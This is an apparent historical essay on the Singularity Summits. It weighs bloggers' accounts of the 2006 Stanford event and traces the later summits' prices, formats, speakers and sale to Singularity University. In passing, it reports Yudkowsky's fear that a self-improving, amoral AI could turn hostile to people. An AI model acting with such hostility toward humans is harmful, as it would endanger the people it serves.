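LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, discussed the Summit together with a workshop on artificial general intelligence held in Maryland a week later. LaBlogga thought both were important because they made clear how much remained to be done. LaBlogga wrote that the thinkers worked in isolation, lacked a common vocabulary (especially on the Singularity) and had a bias against action. The recommendations were regular workshops on chosen problems, a technology roadmap, open-source collaboration, and an organisation to handle marketing and policy.

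The complaint about vocabulary was justified, since even the programme's definition of the Singularity did not fit the keynote speaker's forecasts. Kurzweil's curves and Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion were both called "the Singularity", so a critic of either one could believe they had refuted "the Singularity" without addressing the other.

The complaint about action is weaker because it assumes that everyone wanted to reach the singularity sooner. Someone who shares Bostrom's fears would see some of the reluctance to act as caution. LaBlogga judged the Summit as the meeting of a movement, which should end with a plan. Todd Davies of Stanford had presented it as a public discussion of a controversial idea, and by that standard the disagreement on stage was a success.

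### Who got the loudest applause

Fight Aging! quoted a post called "Singularity Summit Summary" without naming its author. The writer was surprised that, at an event about technological change in the middle of Silicon Valley, "the largest applause was reserved for those with the most reactionary views".

CRN's blogger probably wrote the summary. Fight Aging! grouped its excerpts by writer, with Farber's two reports first, then the publicist's two posts, then CRN's live post and finally the summary. The opinion also fits CRN's blogger, who had just been arguing with McKibben, and a publicist would be unlikely to say publicly that the audience preferred her client's opponents. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it isn't proof.

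Whoever wrote the post sided with the futurists and would presumably have preferred to report the opposite, which makes the claim more believable. Lepre's impression of the audience agrees with it. But the two accounts are less independent than they look. Both writers sympathised with Kurzweil, and people tend to notice applause for views they dislike. Both also used the word "reactionary", which Lepre, who wrote during the following week, could have picked up from the earlier post.

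Even if the claim is true, an enthusiastic minority could have produced the loudest applause of the day while most of the audience disagreed with them. If an enthusiast claps with ten times the sound power of someone being polite, 200 enthusiasts make as much noise as 2,000 polite people, which is more than Memorial Auditorium can seat.

People also clap for reasons other than agreement. The excerpt names no speakers, but McKibben and Hofstadter are the obvious candidates. McKibben gave the last of the eleven talks, and audiences often clap longer at the end of the day. The organisers had also promised that he would appear life-size and in 3D from Maine, which might have earned applause by itself. Hofstadter was a celebrated author who had drawn his own cartoons.

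Fight Aging! nevertheless concluded from the weekend that advocates for its cause had "a way to go" in changing how people think about ageing. In the roundup itself, it advised them to take the most extreme position the facts would allow, so that the middle ground would move towards it. That may be good tactics, but the applause is poor evidence for it, because someone could clap for Hofstadter's doubts about uploading and still want a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

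### What a few bloggers can show

All these writers could have been sincere, because each judged the day by a different standard. Lepre wanted enthusiasm for progress, Science and Reason wanted evidence, and LaBlogga wanted a plan. A talk by Hofstadter could disappoint Lepre, please Science and Reason and leave LaBlogga indifferent, even if all three reported it accurately.

None of this shows what most of the audience thought. Even the views of four attendees chosen at random would be very weak evidence. If one of the four were hostile to Kurzweil, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hostile share of the audience would run from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent.

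Bloggers also choose themselves, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write, so blog coverage tends to overrepresent them. In an invented example, 200 people in an audience of 1,400 feel strongly about the day. If one in 50 of them and one in 600 of the others write about it, the first group produces four posts and the second produces two, so two-thirds of the coverage comes from one-seventh of the audience.

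The accounts are much better evidence for particular events, such as Thrun's jokes or Doctorow's photograph, because many people saw them and could have corrected errors in the reports. The accounts also show that some sympathetic listeners found the mood hostile, but not how many others did.

The claim about applause may still be testable. According to Science and Reason, a web page of Summit coverage had audio of every presentation by July. If those recordings include the applause after each talk, someone could compare its volume and length. The comparison would be rough, because a microphone near the speaker picks up a hall unevenly and an editor may have trimmed the endings, but it would be more reliable than one blogger's impression.

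## What later Singularity Summits kept and changed

Six more Singularity Summits followed between 2007 and 2012, although the press release for the Stanford event contained no promise of another. The summits are easiest to compare by format: host, place, length, price, audience size, number of talks and panels, whether doubters spoke, and whether the organisers published recordings.

The numbers of talks and discussions below come from two indexes of recordings, MIRI's own and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which stops at 2011. Each index omits sessions that the other includes, so the true numbers may be higher. The table leaves out welcomes and introductions.

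| Year | Place | Days | Price | Audience | Talks | Panels, debates and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Memorial Auditorium, Stanford | 1 | Free | About 1,300 to 1,500 | 11, plus Kurzweil's follow-up | 2 |
| 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | 2 | $50 | Perhaps 1,000 | 19 | 5 |
| 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | 1 | Amount unknown | 500 | 13 | 2 |
| 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York | 2 | $498 | Over 800 | 26 | 4 |
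| 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | 2 | $485 to $685 | About 600 | 20 | 2 |
| 2011 | 92nd Street Y, New York | 2 | Unknown | Unknown | 23 | 1 |
| 2012 | Nob Hill Masonic Center, San Francisco | 2 | Unknown | Over 800 expected | 15 | 1 |

### A new host and a rising price

The Singularity Institute replaced Stanford as host in 2007 and kept the role until the series ended. In April 2006 Tyler Emerson had insisted that the Summit was a Stanford event. Sixteen months later, Emerson (2007) named the Institute as the organiser in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* and described the summit as one "I have created". Neither side seems to have explained publicly why Stanford dropped out.

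The $50 ticket for 2007 covered a reserved seat on both days, two lunches and a reception. Emerson said he had kept the price low to attract a large audience, since such events normally cost hundreds of dollars. This does not explain why there was a fee at all. Brad Templeton had recommended a small fee after seeing the empty seats at Stanford, but Emerson did not mention this advice.

The person who put the cost of the Stanford event at $110,000 also wrote that ticket sales in 2007 raised $50,000, which did not cover the cost of the second Summit. At $50 each, that is 1,000 tickets, about as many as the theatre at the Palace of Fine Arts can seat. Fox News reported an audience of "hundreds", which is consistent with that number but too vague to confirm it.

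The reason for charging in 2008 is better documented. Someone at the Institute wrote in an online notice that past Summits had been media successes but not fundraising successes, so Emerson was trying something different. Donors promised to add two dollars for every dollar spent on tickets. Klein's *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (2008) gave the limit as 500 places, and The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) reported that they sold out.

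By 2009 a ticket cost ten times as much as it had in 2007. Myers (2009) reported in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* that a weekend ticket cost $498 and that more than 800 people attended. If 800 people had paid that price, the Institute would have taken in nearly $400,000, but it must have taken in less because speakers and reporters do not usually pay.

The ticket price for the 2010 summit depended on when people booked. The Lifeboat Foundation (2010) published a notice listing tickets at $485 until 1 July, $585 until the end of July and $685 afterwards. Students got $100 off, and anyone could earn $100 for each person they persuaded to pay full price.

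According to the same notice, each ticket was a tax-deductible donation, and almost all of the money supported the Institute's research and academic work. The claim about the money is hard to take literally, since the event also required paying for a hotel ballroom for two days. American law also allows a deduction only for the part of a payment that exceeds the value of what the donor receives. In Foresight Institute's *Join us at Singularity Summit Aug 14-15 on intelligence augmentation* (2010), Christine Peterson called the event "a bit pricey" but for a good cause, and disclosed that she advised the Singularity Institute.

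The free Stanford Summit probably had the largest audience of any Summit. MIRI's claim that the event "regularly attracts over 800" people is wrong for 2008 and doubtful for 2010, when Planet Earth and Humanity's *The Singularity Summit 2010 (day 1)* (2010) estimates that 600 attended. It also describes the room as almost full at seven in the evening, although the ballroom was supposed to have 1,100 seats, so either the estimate was low or the hotel had put out fewer chairs. The higher price may have kept some people away, but the size of the hall also mattered, since the San Jose theatre could not have held even half of the Stanford audience.

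### More talks and less discussion

The Summit lasted one day in 2006, a weekend in 2007, and one day again in 2008. By 2010 it was back to a full weekend, which We Blog the World (2010) contrasted with the "once day long event".

The second day mostly made room for more speakers. Stanford had eleven speakers in a day, and New York had about thirteen talks a day in 2009. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal often critical of transhumanism, complained that the first day's talks were dry, technical and too short to give more than an overview. The Stanford programme was just as crowded, with twelve talks and two panels in eight hours, an average of 34 minutes each before subtracting time for lunch.

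Panels mattered most in 2007, when the organisers divided the programme into blocks and usually ended each one with a panel of people who had just spoken. The last block ended with a dialogue between Kurzweil and three other speakers. Speakers could therefore expect to defend any weak claim within an hour or two, in front of the same audience.

This arrangement did not last. In 2007 there was one discussion for every four talks, and by 2011 there was one for 23 talks. In 2009, when the ratio was about one to six or seven, the blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) suggested that future Summits might work more like seminars, with room for "give-and-take conversations". KurzweilAI's *Singularity Summit 2011* (2011) instead advertised a "TED-style" event, a reference to the conferences known for short, polished lectures.

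The organisers continued to put recordings online but were less consistent about transcripts. MIRI's index links to transcripts of every talk from 2007, but only Yudkowsky's from 2006 and none from 2008. Volunteers filled some of the gaps. One worked through the 2009 talks in order and reported finishing a batch of six.

### Who came back

Only three of the eleven Stanford speakers appear in the later indexes: Kurzweil every year, Yudkowsky in 2007, 2009, 2010 and 2011, and Peterson in 2007. Klein announced Yudkowsky as a speaker for 2008, but neither index has a talk by him from that year. Hofstadter, Bostrom, Thrun, Doctorow, Drexler, More, Smart and McKibben do not appear. Some of them may have declined invitations, so their absence is weak evidence of what the organisers wanted.

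Kurzweil was still the main attraction, though he did not attend the second Summit in person. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil to participate in Singularity Summit via videoconference* (2007) announced a 40-minute slot for him by video link on the Sunday afternoon. In 2009 he gave two talks, and Myers reported "wild applause" when he took the stage. This was quite a change from Stanford if, as one blogger said, the loudest applause there went to the most reactionary speakers. Klein's 2008 announcement quoted Kurzweil as saying that each year's conference was better than the last, and the Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit. Thinking About Thinking* (2009) repeated the quotation word for word.

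Bill Hibbard had complained about James Hughes's absence from Stanford, but Hughes spoke in 2007 and took part in the dialogue with Kurzweil. Hibbard is in neither index. In December 2012, the Institute gave him a $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI and made him a research associate, although he had spent years arguing with Yudkowsky.

The later Summits also attracted more people who built AI or worked closely on it. Thrun was the only head of an AI laboratory at the Stanford Summit. The second Summit included Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Vinge, who had named the Singularity, first appeared in 2008.

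The most consequential guests may have been Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to Cade Metz's history of AI, *Genius Makers* (2021), they used the Summit to meet Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it has been one of the leading AI laboratories ever since. The Summits had brought researchers and investors together since Stanford, and so helped to speed up AI as well as discussion of its dangers.

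### A different kind of doubter

Laughing Squid's *The Singularity Summit 2010* (2010) described the series as a venue for leading thinkers, "whether scientist, enthusiast, or skeptic", and the organisers kept inviting sceptics. In 2008 Kurzweil debated John Horgan, a science journalist who had argued that scientists were nowhere near understanding how brains produce minds. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen spoke about his book *The Great Stagnation*, which argued that American progress had slowed since the 1970s because the easiest gains were gone. Cowen then debated this argument, which is close to the opposite of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, with Michael Vassar, the Institute's president.

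In 2010 the biologist Dennis Bray, who spoke about what cells can do that robots can't, debated the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski on whether people would soon emulate living systems realistically. According to the Summit's press release, reproduced in *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), Sejnowski believed people were ten years from being able to upload themselves. People still can't do this, so if the release reported Sejnowski's view correctly, Bray has been right so far.

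The press release gave more prominence to another speaker, the "Magician-Skeptic" James Randi. Randi was famous for exposing psychics and faith healers, but that doesn't show what he thought about superintelligence. In his talk, he asked whether scientific consensus exists.

Horgan, Cowen and Bray all raised doubts about whether the Singularity would happen or how soon. McKibben had asked people to refuse it even if it was possible, and no title in the later indexes clearly indicates that argument. The closest is a 2011 talk by the novelist David Brin on why making gods would bother anybody. Titles are weak evidence of what speakers said, but the later programmes do seem to have given less room to whether the Singularity was desirable.

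Many other critics stayed away. Myers had to look outside the hall for Ariel Rabkin, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley, who said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. His remark suggests that the Summit had had little effect on ordinary computer science by 2009, at least in his department.

Reporters paid more attention to danger than they had after Stanford. Fox News described Yudkowsky's greatest fear, that a brilliant inventor would create a self-improving but amoral AI that turned hostile. Myers quoted Vassar's prediction that people after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish". Fox News also gave Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as 2029, which was actually his date for a machine that could pass the Turing test.

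At the last Summit, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford presented a study of AI forecasting that he wrote with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. It drew on 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline. The Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported that many forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether they were writing in the 1950s or the 2000s, and that experts did no better than anyone else. Kurzweil's Stanford forecast of 2029, 23 years ahead, falls inside that range. But the newsletter now carries a warning that an error in the dataset affected the findings, so they are poor evidence against him.

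### A wider subject

The 2007 Summit had the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), Vassar said that the programme would extend to consciousness, life extension, quantum computing and the future of the scientific method. He said the move to New York was meant to open the Summit to the East Coast and Europe. Myers met two hedge fund managers there who had flown in from London for the weekend.

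By then there were several rigorous talks on life extension, which one audience member had wanted at Stanford. Templeton, who had been in the audience in 2006, was now a speaker. His 2009 talk about robotic cars was a crowd favourite, partly because he showed videos of DARPA's races, as Thrun had at Stanford.

By 2012 the wider subject had almost replaced the original one. RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012) called the Summit the premier event on "cutting-edge technologies", beginning with robotics and regenerative medicine. This probably appealed more to an audience paying hundreds of dollars than two days on recursive self-improvement would have. But it made the Summit less useful for settling the arguments that had begun at Stanford, because a talk on regrowing tissue has almost no bearing on whether an AI would keep its goals.

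### What the first Summit had inherited

KurzweilAI's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) described the Stanford meeting as the "first academic symposium" on the technological Singularity. But Hofstadter's free debate at Stanford in 2000 already had most of the Summit's format, including a recording put online, so the description is true only if that debate is excluded for having a different name. John Smart was also already running regular conferences on accelerating change.

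The 2006 Summit introduced the Singularity Summit name and the Singularity Institute's role in running the event, and both lasted until 2012. It also kept free admission and a university host from the 2000 event, but the Summit dropped both after a year.

The Institute also continued to use Hofstadter's name. Its announcement for the 2007 Summit quoted him as having said at Stanford that it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to examine the idea seriously. He had meant this as a demand for better arguments, but the Institute used it to promote the event.

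### The sale to Singularity University

The seventh and last Summit took place on 13 and 14 October 2012. According to Mic's *Human Immortality*, the speakers described a future in which everyone lives forever and poverty and violence no longer exist.

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the series. Kurzweil was co-founder and chancellor of the university, a Silicon Valley training organisation that taught business people and others about fast-changing technology. It planned a larger Summit arranged around its own courses, which ranged from energy to entrepreneurship. In the announcement, it named the Institute as the Summit's founder in one place, and Kurzweil and Thiel in another.

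The buyer also got the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. Neither side gave the price in its announcement. According to the Institute's newsletter, most of the money would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The Institute was to remain a co-producer "in some succeeding years", but MIRI's index lists no Summit after 2012. Singularity University later held its own summits.

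Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, gave the reasons in the newsletter. For twelve years the Institute had mostly worked to build a movement, through the Summit, the online forum Less Wrong and other programmes. He judged this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because the Institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. He did not say how many of those supporters the Summit had brought in, and Less Wrong may well have brought in more.

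In Singularity University's announcement, Muehlhauser added that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute was founded to study self-improving AI. The Institute still had to choose a new name, and on 30 January 2013 it announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). Researchers had told the Institute that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".
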